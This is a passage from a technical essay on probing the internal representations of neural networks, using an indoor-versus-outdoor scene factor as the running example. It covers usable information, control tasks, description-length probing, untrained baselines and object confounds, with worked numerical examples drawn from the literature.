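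Every layer before the final step therefore has exactly as much mutual information with indoor versus outdoor as the pixels do. The same is true of the camera, the colour of the carpet and anything else that varies between pictures. Alain and Bengio ask whether a given layer contains any information about a factor. For this network the answer is uninteresting, because the layer contains some whenever the picture does, and no probe is needed to find that out.

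Jacobsen and colleagues found that a linear classifier's accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories still rose from block to block, much as it did in a ResNet. It rose most steeply in the last three layers and ended slightly above the network's own 77%. They averaged over positions before fitting the classifier, so the caveat about Alain and Bengio's averages applies here too. But the complete layers all held the same information, because the network was designed to preserve it.

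Some of that information is very easily lost. The researchers measured how small changes to one picture, which they call typical, affect the last layer. Of the 150,528 independent directions in which the picture can change, 1,000 account for 80% of the total squared effect, and 10,000 account for 97%. A change along most of the other directions hardly alters the activations, so a little noise would hide it. Information about such a change still counts as present because mutual information with exact activations doesn't depend on how small a difference is.

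Information may be present almost automatically in ordinary networks too. Pimentel and colleagues argue this for BERT, a network that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, which they consider a mild assumption, one could in principle recover each sentence from its vectors. The vectors then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They conclude that probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all" unless researchers define what makes information easy to extract.

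The same reasoning works for an image classifier if different photographs never produce identical activations. They could, because many layers replace negative numbers with zero or average over positions, but exact matches across thousands of numbers are probably rare. In any finite collection without such matches, a table listing each activation vector with its label would classify every picture correctly, but it would be useless for new pictures.

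### Information that a probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition that takes the difficulty of extraction into account. They begin by choosing a predictive family V, a set of predictors that someone is allowed to use. A predictor f takes the activations z and returns a probability f[z](s) for each value s of the factor. It can also make a prediction without seeing any activations, written f[∅](s). They then define

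H_V(S|Z) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[z](s) that any f in V achieves,

H_V(S|∅) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[∅](s) that any f in V achieves,

I_V(Z→S) = H_V(S|∅) − H_V(S|Z).

The last quantity, called V-information, measures how much the activations help someone who is limited to the predictors in V. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information.

For linear probes, V consists of the functions softmax(Wz + b), with softmax(b) as the prediction when there are no activations. The best prediction without activations is the proportions of indoor and outdoor pictures, so H_V(S|∅) = H(S). The V-information is then H(S) minus the cross-entropy of the best linear probe. Pimentel and colleagues' lower bound on mutual information is the same expression, computed for any given probe. For a well-fitted linear probe, this difference is therefore both a lower bound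 on all the information about S in the layer and an estimate of the information that linear probes can use.

Usable information can grow with depth because the data processing inequality doesn't apply to it. Xu and colleagues compare this to decryption. If unlimited computation could recover the key, an encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as its plain text, but a reader with limited computing power can use only the plain text. Similarly, a linear probe on a later layer of a network benefits from the computation between that layer and an earlier one. As a function of the earlier layer's activations, the probe is a non-linear predictor, so it falls outside V, the set of linear predictors.

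A linear step, such as a convolution, can't increase the information available to linear probes that see the complete layer, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear. Any increase has to come from the non-linear steps. This agrees with Alain and Bengio's result for untrained layers, where the probe's error on digits fell from 8% to 2% and the largest effect came from the first step that replaced negative numbers with zero.

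Xu and colleagues also show the difference on short videos of moving digits. When the digits follow fixed rules, every pair of frames has the same mutual information, however far apart the frames are. But when the researchers limited the predictors to a network that generates images pixel by pixel, nearby frames predicted each other better than distant ones, and the researchers could recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

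V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. General methods for estimating mutual information do badly with vectors as long as those in a network. For V-information, Xu and colleagues prove that with families of limited complexity, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N examples.

A drawback of this definition is that every result depends on the choice of V. On three datasets about people, Xu and colleagues found that when a representation hid an attribute such as gender from one family of networks, a different family could often recover it. Recent work still uses the definition this way. For instance, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can have high mutual information with a factor but little usable information if it encodes the factor in a highly non-linear form.

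### Why a failed linear probe does not show absence

The exclusive-or is the simplest example of such a form. Suppose a layer has two units, z₁ and z₂, each of which is either 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The scene is indoor if the units differ and outdoor if they are equal. The two units together determine the scene label, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit, the maximum. Either unit alone gives no information about the label, because half the pictures are indoor whatever its value.

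A linear classifier outputs "indoor" when w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + b is positive. A classifier that gets all four combinations right must make this sum positive for (0, 1) and (1, 0), which together give w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. It must also make the sum zero or negative for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which together give w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These inequalities contradict each other, so a linear classifier can get at most three combinations right, for example by outputting "indoor" when z₁ + z₂ exceeds 0.5.

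| z₁, z₂ | Scene | Linear threshold on z₁ + z₂ | u₁ + u₂ (defined below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | outdoor | outdoor | 0 |
| 0, 1 | indoor | indoor | 1 |
| 1, 0 | indoor | indoor | 1 |
| 1, 1 | outdoor | indoor (wrong) | 0 |

Logistic regression does even worse. With all its weights at zero, it gives "indoor" a probability of one half for every picture. Raising w₁ would increase that probability whenever z₁ is 1. This helps for (1, 0) and hurts equally for (1, 1), so to first order the loss doesn't change. The same is true of w₂ and b. Because the loss is convex, zero weights are the best fit. The cross-entropy is 1 bit, so the layer contains no usable information for linear probes, even though it completely determines the answer.

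A small non-linear probe solves the problem. It computes two hidden units,

u₁ = max(0, z₁ − z₂) and u₂ = max(0, z₂ − z₁),

and answers "indoor" when u₁ + u₂ exceeds 0.5. As the last column of the table shows, it is right every time. If the network itself computed u₁ and u₂ in its next layer, a linear probe would succeed there. The information usable by linear probes would rise from 0 to 1 bit between the two layers, while the mutual information stayed at 1 bit.

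Real layers have thousands of units, and indoor versus outdoor is closely tied to colour and layout, so a network is unlikely to encode the factor only in this form. But part of the information could easily be encoded this way, in which case a linear probe would underestimate the total.

One successful probe is therefore enough to show that information is present, but proving that it is absent would mean ruling out every possible classifier. Researchers have sometimes overlooked this difference. Belinkov quotes one group that took low accuracy as a sign that a network's internal state does not represent the information. Another group wrote that a property no classifier can predict "is not encoded", then corrected this to "not encoded in a useful way". The correction is close to what one can conclude under Xu and colleagues' definition, provided that the experimenter names the family of probes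 and had enough pictures to fit them well.

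## How much of the score is the probe's own work?

A probe that does well on held-out pictures shows that a layer contains information about whether a scene is indoors or outdoors, but not that training made the information readable. The pixels already contain it, random filters can make it easier to read, and the probe itself learns from labelled pictures. Researchers estimate these contributions by running the same probe on an untrained network, training the probe on invented labels, or counting how many labelled pictures it needs.

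### A linear probe can fit random labels

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many ways a flat boundary can divide a set of points. Suppose n points in d dimensions are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. There are 2^n ways to label them with two classes. A linear classifier has D = d + 1 adjustable numbers, the d weights and an offset. Let C(n, D) be the number of labellings it can reproduce.

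Now add one more point. Every labelling that the classifier could reproduce before can be extended by putting the new point on at least one side. Both sides are possible if a boundary that gives the old labels can pass exactly through the new point, because a slight tilt then moves the point to either side. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one adjustable number, so this happens for C(n, D − 1) labellings. Therefore

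C(n + 1, D) = C(n, D) + C(n, D − 1).

One point can have either label, so C(1, D) = 2, and repeated use of the rule gives

C(n, d + 1) = 2 × [(n − 1 choose 0) + (n − 1 choose 1) + … + (n − 1 choose d)].

When n is at most d + 1, the bracket includes every non-zero term and adds up to 2^(n − 1). The total is then 2^n, so a linear probe can reproduce any labelling.

If a layer has 4,096 units and an experimenter labels 1,000 pictures by tossing a coin, a linear probe can still get all 1,000 right, though it will get only about half right on new pictures. Preventing this fit takes many more pictures. With 7,500, the probe can still fit almost any labelling. With 8,194, which is 2(d + 1) for a layer of d units, it can fit half of all possible labellings, and with 9,000 almost none. Accuracy on the training pictures is therefore meaningless for most indoor–outdoor experiments, which have to be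 judged on held-out pictures.

A low held-out score can also mislead. If many boundaries fit the training pictures perfectly, the probe may settle on one that works badly elsewhere, even though a good one exists. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, tried to calculate how many examples are enough. They use a standard bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted probe's accuracy is within

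√(2 log(2|F| / δ) / n)

of the best possible, where |F| is the number of different probes that the computer can represent. For 4,096 dimensions and δ = 10⁻⁸, they conclude that about 40,000 examples bring the gap down to five percentage points.

That figure depends on a counting mistake. Zhu and colleagues calculate |F| by multiplying the 2³² values each weight can take by the number of weights. But the weights vary independently, so |F| is 2³² raised to the power of 4,097. With that correction, their formula gives about 73 million examples, far more than anyone needs in practice. Their recommendations did work in their own tests on sentences, so the method may be a useful rule of thumb. A simpler check is to plot the held-out score against the number of training pictures and see whether it is still rising.

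### Untrained networks

Held-out scores rule out memorised noise, but they don't separate what the network learned from what its architecture provides without training. The architecture's contribution can be large. Alain and Bengio used untrained layers to reduce error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. Overfitting can't explain the drop, because they stopped fitting each probe when its score on 10,000 validation pictures stopped improving.

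Cover's argument helps explain this. A random filter followed by a step that sets negative numbers to zero produces a non-linear function of the pixels. A layer with many such filters gives the probe more dimensions, even if the filters have learned nothing about digits. A flat boundary in those dimensions corresponds to a bent boundary among the pixels.

The remedy is an untrained baseline, the score of the same probe on the same architecture with random weights. Suppose an indoor–outdoor probe scores 94% on a trained network and 88% on the untrained one. The factor is decodable from both, but training raised the score by six points and halved the errors. The experimenter can then claim that training made the factor more decodable, not just that it is decodable. Equal scores would mean that training left the factor as easy to read as before, and a higher score on the untrained network would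 mean that training made it harder to read. Hermann and Lampinen compared trained and untrained vision networks in this way for shape, texture and colour. Xiao and colleagues got 94.1% from OverFeat without such a baseline.

How much the baseline matters depends on the property. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied ELMo, a language network that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. Their baseline kept ELMo's learned vectors for single words but put an untrained network on top. A linear probe for part of speech (noun, verb and so on) got 96.3% on the untrained network, and 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's two upper layers, so training those layers apparently added less than one point. A similar probe for finding the word that each word grammatically depends on got 79.9% on the untrained network, but 89.7% and 84.5% on the trained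 layers.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang worried mainly that a probe could learn the task by itself. They created what they call a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, keeping each tag about as common as in the real data. For example, "run" might be tagged as an adjective in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned the invented tags, so the probe has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise its tag. The probe can also tag words in held-out sentences because most of them occur in the training sentences.

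They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. The table gives their results for part of speech on ELMo's first upper layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

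Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the random ones, so most of the extra capacity was evidently useful only for memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the usual way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

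Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first upper layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify each word, and that the probe uses this.

Their explanation also implies a weakness of the measure, since the control score depends on the layer as well as on the probe. The same kind of linear probe got 75.7% of the random tags right on the untrained network, 71.2% on ELMo's first upper layer and 65.2% on its second (accuracy minus selectivity). *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found the same problem with a different probing method. That method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, although other tests in the paper suggested that it was highly selective. The paper therefore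 questions whether success on a control task can be attributed to the probe alone.

Control tasks are harder to apply to images than to words, because a word occurs many times and a photograph usually only once. If each photograph gets its own random label, a probe can't do better than chance on new photographs, and selectivity is just accuracy above chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a control of this sort, shuffling labels between whole sequences. On a task about whether a count is odd or even, the control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real ones reached almost 100%. A control that stays at chance is a good check for experimental errors, but it doesn't measure how much the probe can memorise about recurring things.

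Belinkov considers it unclear how to apply control tasks beyond properties of single words. One option is to assign the random labels by some other recurring feature, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position. Its probes take an internal state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning and predict whether inserting it elsewhere will help the model. States from early steps help more often, so a probe might succeed just by detecting the step. One control gives all states from the same step the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states from the same step, so a probe can learn only the step's success rate. All 50 real probes beat this second control. The average gap in AUC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

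For indoor versus outdoor, the scene categories in the SUN collection could take the place of words. The experimenter would assign each category to class A or class B at random, so that kitchens and wheat fields might be A, and bedrooms and beaches B. A high score on these labels would mean that the probe can recognise individual categories and memorise their classes, and it could do the same for indoor and outdoor. Testing the probe on categories missing from its training set is a more direct safeguard, because it can't have memorised their classes.

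Control tasks remain a standard recommendation, but high selectivity doesn't prove that the activations encode the property itself. A probe that relied entirely on the amount of green in a picture could have high selectivity for indoor versus outdoor, because greenness doesn't help with a random grouping of scenes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying the internal workings of AI systems, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property.

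### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues see a "false dichotomy" in the question behind control tasks, whether the network encodes a property or the probe has merely learned to predict it. A probe can learn to predict a word's part of speech from its vector only if the vector contains information about part of speech. Restricting the probe only worsens the estimate of that information.

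Pimentel and colleagues also criticise how the control tasks work. The best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table that stores each word's tag and guesses the most common tag for unknown words, so choosing probes for their selectivity favours those that memorise badly. Pimentel and colleagues question why memorising should be penalised when people learn words that way. Hewitt and Liang had noticed that their larger probe often mistook names such as "Systems" in a company's title for plurals, and thought it might be combining cues too freely. Pimentel and colleagues see such errors as a reason to find a better probe, since the larger one was more accurate overall.

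Their alternative is to change the activations and leave the labels alone. They apply a control function c that discards part of the vector's information, for instance everything except which word it is. For a property T and vectors R, the gain is

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)),

the information about T that c throws away. They estimated it for part of speech in eleven languages using BERT. For each estimate they trained 50 probes with different settings and kept the best. In English, the remaining uncertainty was 0.39 bit given vectors for single words and 0.23 bit given BERT's vectors, a gain of 0.16 bit. But in six languages the estimated gain was negative, down to −0.13 bit in Turkish.

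The data processing inequality means that a true gain can't be negative. Pimentel and colleagues explain that their probes had too little data to get close to the ideal probe. Even the strongest available probe therefore measured, in part, how easy the information was to learn. They acknowledge this but leave defining ease of extraction to others.

Pimentel and colleagues want to know how much information a layer contains, while Hewitt and Liang want to know how much of a probe's success comes from the way the layer arranges that information. A large network trained from scratch to tell indoor from outdoor pictures could be called a very strong probe on the pixels. Its accuracy would help show how much information the pixels contain, but not that the information is conveniently arranged. Likewise, a strong probe on a late layer of ResNet-50 can test whether training has destroyed the information,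 while a linear probe can test whether a flat boundary can recover it. With Xu and colleagues' V-information, the experimenter handles this difference by specifying which predictors are allowed.

The choice of control matters less than the dispute suggests. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that randomly changing the labels and randomly changing the activations are equivalent controls. Belinkov reports that Pimentel and other colleagues, in another 2020 paper, recommended showing how accuracy trades off against complexity across a range of probes.

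### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combine a probe's accuracy with the effort needed to reach it. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations of the same n examples, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, an efficient code needs about −log₂ p bits to send that label.

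Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so they build one as they go, using what Voita and Titov call the online code. They agree on the type of probe, its starting weights and its training procedure, and divide the examples into blocks ending at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n. Alice sends the first block without a probe, which takes log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its probabilities to send the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. If p_i is the probe trained on the first t_i examples, the total length is

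L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_{i=1}^{S−1} Σ_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} log₂ p_i(y_j | h_j).

The code tests every probe on examples it has not yet seen. A layer that lets the probe learn quickly gives a short code, because Alice can send more of the labels using few bits.

Suppose we probe two layers, A and B, using 800 pictures, half indoor and half outdoor. Assume each probe's confidence always matches its accuracy, so a probe with error rate e needs h(e) bits per label, where h is the two-class entropy.

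| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Layer A: accuracy, bits | Layer B: accuracy, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | nothing | 50%, 50 | 50%, 50 |
| 51–100 | 50 pictures | 85%, 30 | 60%, 49 |
| 101–200 | 100 pictures | 90%, 47 | 70%, 88 |
| 201–400 | 200 pictures | 90%, 94 | 80%, 144 |
| 401–800 | 400 pictures | 90%, 188 | 90%, 188 |
| Total | | 409 bits | 519 bits |

Both probes end with 90% accuracy, but layer B's labels take 110 more bits to send. If Alice and Bob had started with the final probe, sending the labels would have taken 375 bits for either layer. Learning the probe therefore adds 34 bits for layer A and 144 for layer B. Sending the labels without a probe would take 800 bits.

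In Voita and Titov's experiments, code length often separated cases that accuracy did not. On ELMo's lowest layer, a probe with two hidden layers got 93.7% of the real part-of-speech tags right and 96.3% of the random ones. The online code needed 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. Accuracy therefore made the random tags look better encoded, while code length favored the real ones. Across ten settings of the probe's size and depth, accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order in eight, and code length in none. Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly. In another set of part-of-speech tests, accuracy was 97.8% on the trained network and 95.7% on the untrained one, while the codes took 192,000 and 294,000 bits.

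Voita and Titov also tried a code whose length includes the description of the probe's weights, and which removes units that add more to that length than they save. It left between 33 and 75 units in each hidden layer for the real tags, and between 137 and 481 for the random ones. Both codes gave similar results. They take this as a sign that the same regularity in the activations lets a probe learn from few examples and stay small.

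Description length still depends on how many examples the experimenter has. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) compares two representations of the same data. One is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong. The other is a string of bits that determines the label exactly, according to whether certain positions hold an odd or even number of ones. The noisy copy allows better predictions and gives a shorter code when examples are few, but the ranking reverses when there are enough for a suitable learning method to find the exact rule.

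Whitney and colleagues propose setting a target loss and counting the examples needed to reach it. With a target of 0.5 bit per label, layer A in the table needs between 50 and 100 pictures, and layer B between 200 and 400. Collecting more pictures wouldn't change these numbers, but choosing another target would.

### Description length for image networks

Language researchers still use description length, as in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), but Li, Bornschein and Hutter (2023) applied it to images in *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching*. They took ResNets and vision transformers trained on ImageNet and computed the online code on 19 other image datasets. They ran probes with zero to seven hidden layers side by side and weighted each one's predictions by how well it had done so far, so the experimenter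 doesn't have to choose a probe strength in advance. A simple probe can get the most weight while there are few examples and a deeper one can get it later, but the deeper one's early mistakes still lengthen the code.

The networks' ranking depended on the measure. A ResNet-50 trained on object labels came third of six by linear-probe accuracy, fifth when deeper probes were allowed, and last by description length. However, the differences among the bottom four were too small to be statistically significant, so its exact place is uncertain.

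None of the 19 datasets is labeled for indoor versus outdoor, but several are labeled for other incidental factors, such as the number of objects or the angle of view. For these, the best probes on the object-trained ResNet-50 had two to four hidden layers. On the SUN collection's 397 scene categories, the best probe had one hidden layer for all three sizes of object-trained ResNet. So a linear probe on these networks probably misses some scene information that a slightly stronger probe could learn from the same pictures.

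## Is the probe reading the scene or the objects in it?

A probe for indoor versus outdoor can do well without any information about the surroundings, because toasters are mostly indoors and cows mostly outdoors. Training a network to recognize objects gives it activations that distinguish toasters from cows, and a probe can use this difference to guess the scene. The object is then a confound, a property that is correlated with the factor in the data and could produce the score by itself. Comparing the network with an untrained one doesn't remove the confound, because training makes objects easier to read from the activations. The trained network could therefore score higher even if it had learned nothing about scenes.

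### A worked example

Suppose half of the pictures show household objects, 90% of them indoors, and the other half show vehicles and livestock, 90% of them outdoors. A probe that reads only the object group can predict "indoor" for household objects and "outdoor" for the rest, and be right 90% of the time. If we discard pictures until each group is half indoors and half outdoors, the probe's predictions stay the same, so its accuracy falls to 50%. Another probe that scores 80% on the balanced pictures must be reading something besides the object group.

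The training pictures have to be balanced too. Suppose the layer also carries a scene cue, such as the colour of the light, that is right for 80% of indoor pictures and 80% of outdoor ones, whatever the object. For a household object, the odds of "indoor" are 9 to 1. An outdoor cue is four times as likely in an outdoor picture as in an indoor one, so it lowers the odds to 9 to 4, and "indoor" is still the better guess. The best probe trained on the original pictures therefore always follows the object group. It scores 90% on those pictures and 50% on balanced ones, the same as it would without the cue. A probe trained on balanced pictures would use the cue and score 80%.

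Balancing broad groups of objects isn't enough either. Household objects include both toasters and garden chairs, so even after balancing, the indoor pictures might show mostly toasters and the outdoor ones mostly garden chairs. The experimenter has to balance each object category separately and leave out categories that occur in only one setting.

### How much an object gives away

*Statistics of high-level scene context* (Greene, 2013) analysed 3,499 photographs from eight indoor and eight outdoor scene categories, in which four people had labelled 48,167 objects. Using only the number of times each of 617 object names occurred in a picture, a linear classifier distinguished indoor, urban and natural scenes with 98% accuracy. However, these labels cover nearly everything visible, including sky and ceilings, whereas an ImageNet label names one main object.

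People can often tell from a single object whether a scene is indoors or outdoors. In *Disentangling diagnostic object properties for human scene categorization*, Wiesmann and Võ (2023) cut one object out of each of 240 photographs, pasted it on a grey background and showed it to 64 people for one second. The participants judged indoor versus outdoor correctly 96.6% of the time. The researchers had chosen typical, easily recognised objects, which probably helped.

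Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), in *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, ran a similar test on LLaVA and InternVL, two models that answer questions about images. They used 2,392 objects from Greene's photographs, again on grey. LLaVA got indoor versus outdoor right for 93.8% of them and InternVL for 85.0%. Given only the object's name, the language models underlying LLaVA and InternVL scored 99% and 93%. The photographs came from eight scene categories that are easy to tell apart, so names might predict indoor versus outdoor less well in a more varied collection.

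When the models failed to pick an object's name from a list of eight, LLaVA still got indoor versus outdoor right 88.7% of the time, and InternVL 67.1%. Vilas and colleagues take this as a sign that the models process scene information partly separately from object identity. But a model that mistakes a bed for a sofa will still place it indoors. A cut-out object also keeps its size, texture and lighting, and size was the strongest predictor of whether the models got indoor versus outdoor right.

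Even if the main object appeared equally often in indoor and outdoor pictures, the objects around it would still reveal the setting. Greene lists 17 objects, including chairs, clocks and doors, that occurred at least ten times in each setting, so an experimenter could build a balanced sample from them. But when she listed the ten most frequent pairs of objects for each scene category, no pair appeared on both an indoor and an outdoor list.

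Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, found this problem with gender. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise objects in COCO pictures of people. A small classifier could predict whether a picture showed a man or a woman with 70.5% accuracy using the network's outputs, and 67.7% using the true object labels. They then balanced the pictures so that each object appeared about equally often with men and women, and trained the network again. The classifier's accuracy was now only 53.2% using the true labels, but still 63.2% using the outputs. In a second dataset, labelled for activities, accuracy after balancing was 54.0% using the labels and 74.8% using the outputs.

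Wang and colleagues suggest that the remaining information about gender comes from unlabelled things correlated with it, such as children in pictures of cooking. It could also come from the person's own appearance. Similarly, a probe that scores 80% on balanced indoor and outdoor pictures might be using the light, the walls or an unlabelled kettle.

### Conditional probing

Balancing throws pictures away. The alternative is to keep them all and measure what the activations add to the object label. With S for the scene, Z for the activations and Y for the object category, the quantity wanted is the conditional mutual information

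I(S;Z | Y) = H(S|Y) − H(S|Y,Z).

The first term is the uncertainty about the scene that remains once the object is known, and the second is what remains once the activations are known too. In the worked example, with Y as the object group, H(S|Y) is h(0.9) = 0.47 bit, so no layer can add more than 0.47 bit about the scene. A category that occurs only indoors adds nothing to H(S|Y), because knowing the object already determines the scene.

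It might seem simpler to probe the layer, probe the object label and subtract one score from the other. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, call this baselined probing and point out a flaw: a layer loses credit for whatever it lacks that the baseline has, even if it also holds something new. Their own method gives the baseline B to both probes and computes

Perf([B; Z]) − Perf([B; 0]),

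where Perf is performance on held-out data, [B; Z] is the two vectors joined end to end, and 0 is a vector of zeros. For scenes, B could have one entry per object category, with a one for the category shown and zeros elsewhere. If Perf is the negative cross-entropy, the result estimates conditional V-information, the usable information that the activations add to the baseline for the chosen family of probes.

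The table shows the results, in bits, of applying both methods to the worked example. The object group is the baseline, and the 80% cue is the scene information.

| What the layer holds | Probe on the layer alone | Baselined probing | Conditional probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object group only | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Scene cue only | 0.278 | −0.253 | 0.105 |
| Both | 0.636 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Baselined probing scores the layer with only the scene cue below the baseline, although that cue is what the experimenter is looking for. The last row also shows why she should measure cross-entropy instead of accuracy. The cue never changes the best guess on the original pictures, so accuracy is 90% with or without it, and conditional probing based on accuracy would give zero.

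Hewitt and colleagues used the method to test Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that part-of-speech probes do better on ELMo's first upper layer than on the second because the first makes words easier to identify. Their baseline was ELMo's vectors for single words. The two layers scored 0.20 and 0.16 bits with baselined probing, but 0.22 and 0.20 bits with conditional probing, so easier word identification seems to explain about half of the gap between them. In RoBERTa, a deeper language network, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in the later layers under baselined probing, but conditional probing showed that the part not available from single words lasts much longer.

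A linear probe on the joined vector gives each object category its own offset but uses the same weights on the activations for all categories. So it can't treat a green background as a sign of "outdoor" for chairs and ignore it for houseplants. Separate probes for each category could, but they would need many pictures per category.

The category also leaves out a lot about the object. A folding chair may be a canvas camping chair or a wooden one from a village hall. If the activations distinguish the two, conditional probing will count the difference as information about the scene.

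### A random grouping of object categories

It also helps to know how high a probe could score using only the network's encoding of objects. A control task that replaces the scene categories with random groups of object categories can help estimate this. For example, class A might contain toasters and cows, and class B sofas and tractors.

A linear probe may well learn to predict these classes. Let μ_k be the average activations for category k, and let t_k be +1 if the category is in class A and −1 if it is in B. The probe needs weights w for which

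w · μ_k = t_k for every category k.

If the averages are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), these equations have a solution for any choice of signs on the right. A picture of category k has activations μ_k + ε, where ε is its deviation from the average. Its score is t_k + w · ε, which has the correct sign as long as w · ε lies between −1 and 1. A linear probe can therefore read any grouping of the categories if the pictures lie close enough to their category averages.

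The category averages can be linearly independent only if there are at least as many dimensions as categories. The last block of ResNet-50 meets this condition, with 2048 dimensions after pooling for 1000 categories. But accurate object recognition doesn't guarantee linear independence. If the averages lay around a circle, a softmax classifier could still identify every category, but no straight line could separate every second category from the rest.

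A fair control should also copy the exceptions, such as a sofa on a lawn. If every category has the same number of pictures, the experimenter can record each category's share of indoor pictures, shuffle these shares among the categories, and randomly label the pictures in each category to match its new share. If the indoor–outdoor probe scores 90% and probes for the random labels average 89%, the object code could explain nearly the whole score.

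An average of 70% for the random groupings would be harder to interpret. The layer might hold information about the surroundings, or it might place household objects close together, which would make the real grouping easier to learn than a random one. Finding out which would require balancing or conditional probing.

### Chairs on any background

Researchers can break a correlation more thoroughly by generating their own images. In *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, Aubry and Russell rendered thousands of 3D models of chairs, cars, sofas, beds and toilets. In each experiment they varied the model, which they call style, and one other factor, such as viewpoint, lighting or background colour. Every model appeared with every setting of the other factor, so the object gave no clue to the background.

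For model m and background b, let F(m, b) be the activations of a layer minus their overall average. Averaging F over all backgrounds gives a part that depends only on the model, and averaging over all models gives a part that depends only on the background. This splits the activations into

F(m, b) = F_style(m) + F_background(b) + Δ(m, b),

where the residual Δ covers whatever the two separate parts can't account for. Because all combinations occur equally often, the three parts are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the total. Each part can then be expressed as a share of the layer's variance.

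Aubry and Russell compared AlexNet, which was trained on objects from ImageNet, with a network of the same architecture trained on scenes from the Places database. The table gives the shares for the background experiment, averaged over the five kinds of object.

| Network and layer | Background colour | Style | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object-trained, last pooling layer | 17.3% | 63.7% | 19.0% |
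| Object-trained, last hidden layer | 14.4% | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| Scene-trained, last pooling layer | 24.3% | 51.5% | 24.2% |
| Scene-trained, last hidden layer | 35.1% | 40.9% | 24.0% |

Background colour still affects the last hidden layer of the object-trained network, and the object can't explain this effect. In the scene-trained network, background colour's share of the variation is more than twice as large. Aubry and Russell suggest that colour is more informative about the type of scene than about an object's category.

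The experiment avoids the object confound, but a plain background colour is very different from a kitchen or a meadow. A factor's share of variance also differs from its probe score, because a linear probe can read a factor that accounts for 1% of the variance if little else varies along the same direction.

In Aubry and Russell's rendered pictures, the share of variance due to viewpoint fell in the later layers while the share due to style rose. They found the same trend, though weaker, in ETH-80, a set of photographs of 80 objects from 41 viewpoints each. One could adapt their experiment to indoor and outdoor scenes by rendering the same chairs in rooms and gardens. With photographs, one would have to mask the objects or take matched pairs.

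### Age and blood pressure

Researchers cannot change a patient's age and keep everything else the same. In *Using a Cross-Task Grid of Linear Probes to Interpret CNN Model Predictions*, Blumer, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) therefore measured how much the existing correlations in their data could explain. The dataset contained 140,000 photographs of retinas from 68,000 patients, with 93 variables such as age, sex and blood pressure. The team trained a separate Inception v3 network to predict each variable, then fitted linear probes for all 93 variables at 19 layers of every network, about 164,000 probes in total.

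A probe might predict blood pressure from a network trained to predict age only because older people tend to have higher blood pressure. To check, Blumer and colleagues also predicted each variable from two single numbers: the true value of the variable the network was trained on, and the network's estimate of it. These predictions were usually much worse than the probe's, so the activations held more information than the correlation could explain. For systolic blood pressure in the age network, however, the results were comparable.

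The same comparison would work for scenes. The experimenter would predict indoor versus outdoor from the true object label, from the network's 1000 output probabilities, and from the activations of an earlier layer. Including the output probabilities is useful because they carry more information about the picture than the label does, such as how the network divides probability between a sofa and a park bench.

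The method has two weaknesses. Like baselined probing, it compares separate scores, so it can miss new information in a layer that lacks some of the old information. And a linear regression on age can't fit a curved relationship between age and blood pressure, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. Object labels avoid the second problem because a classifier can fit each category separately.

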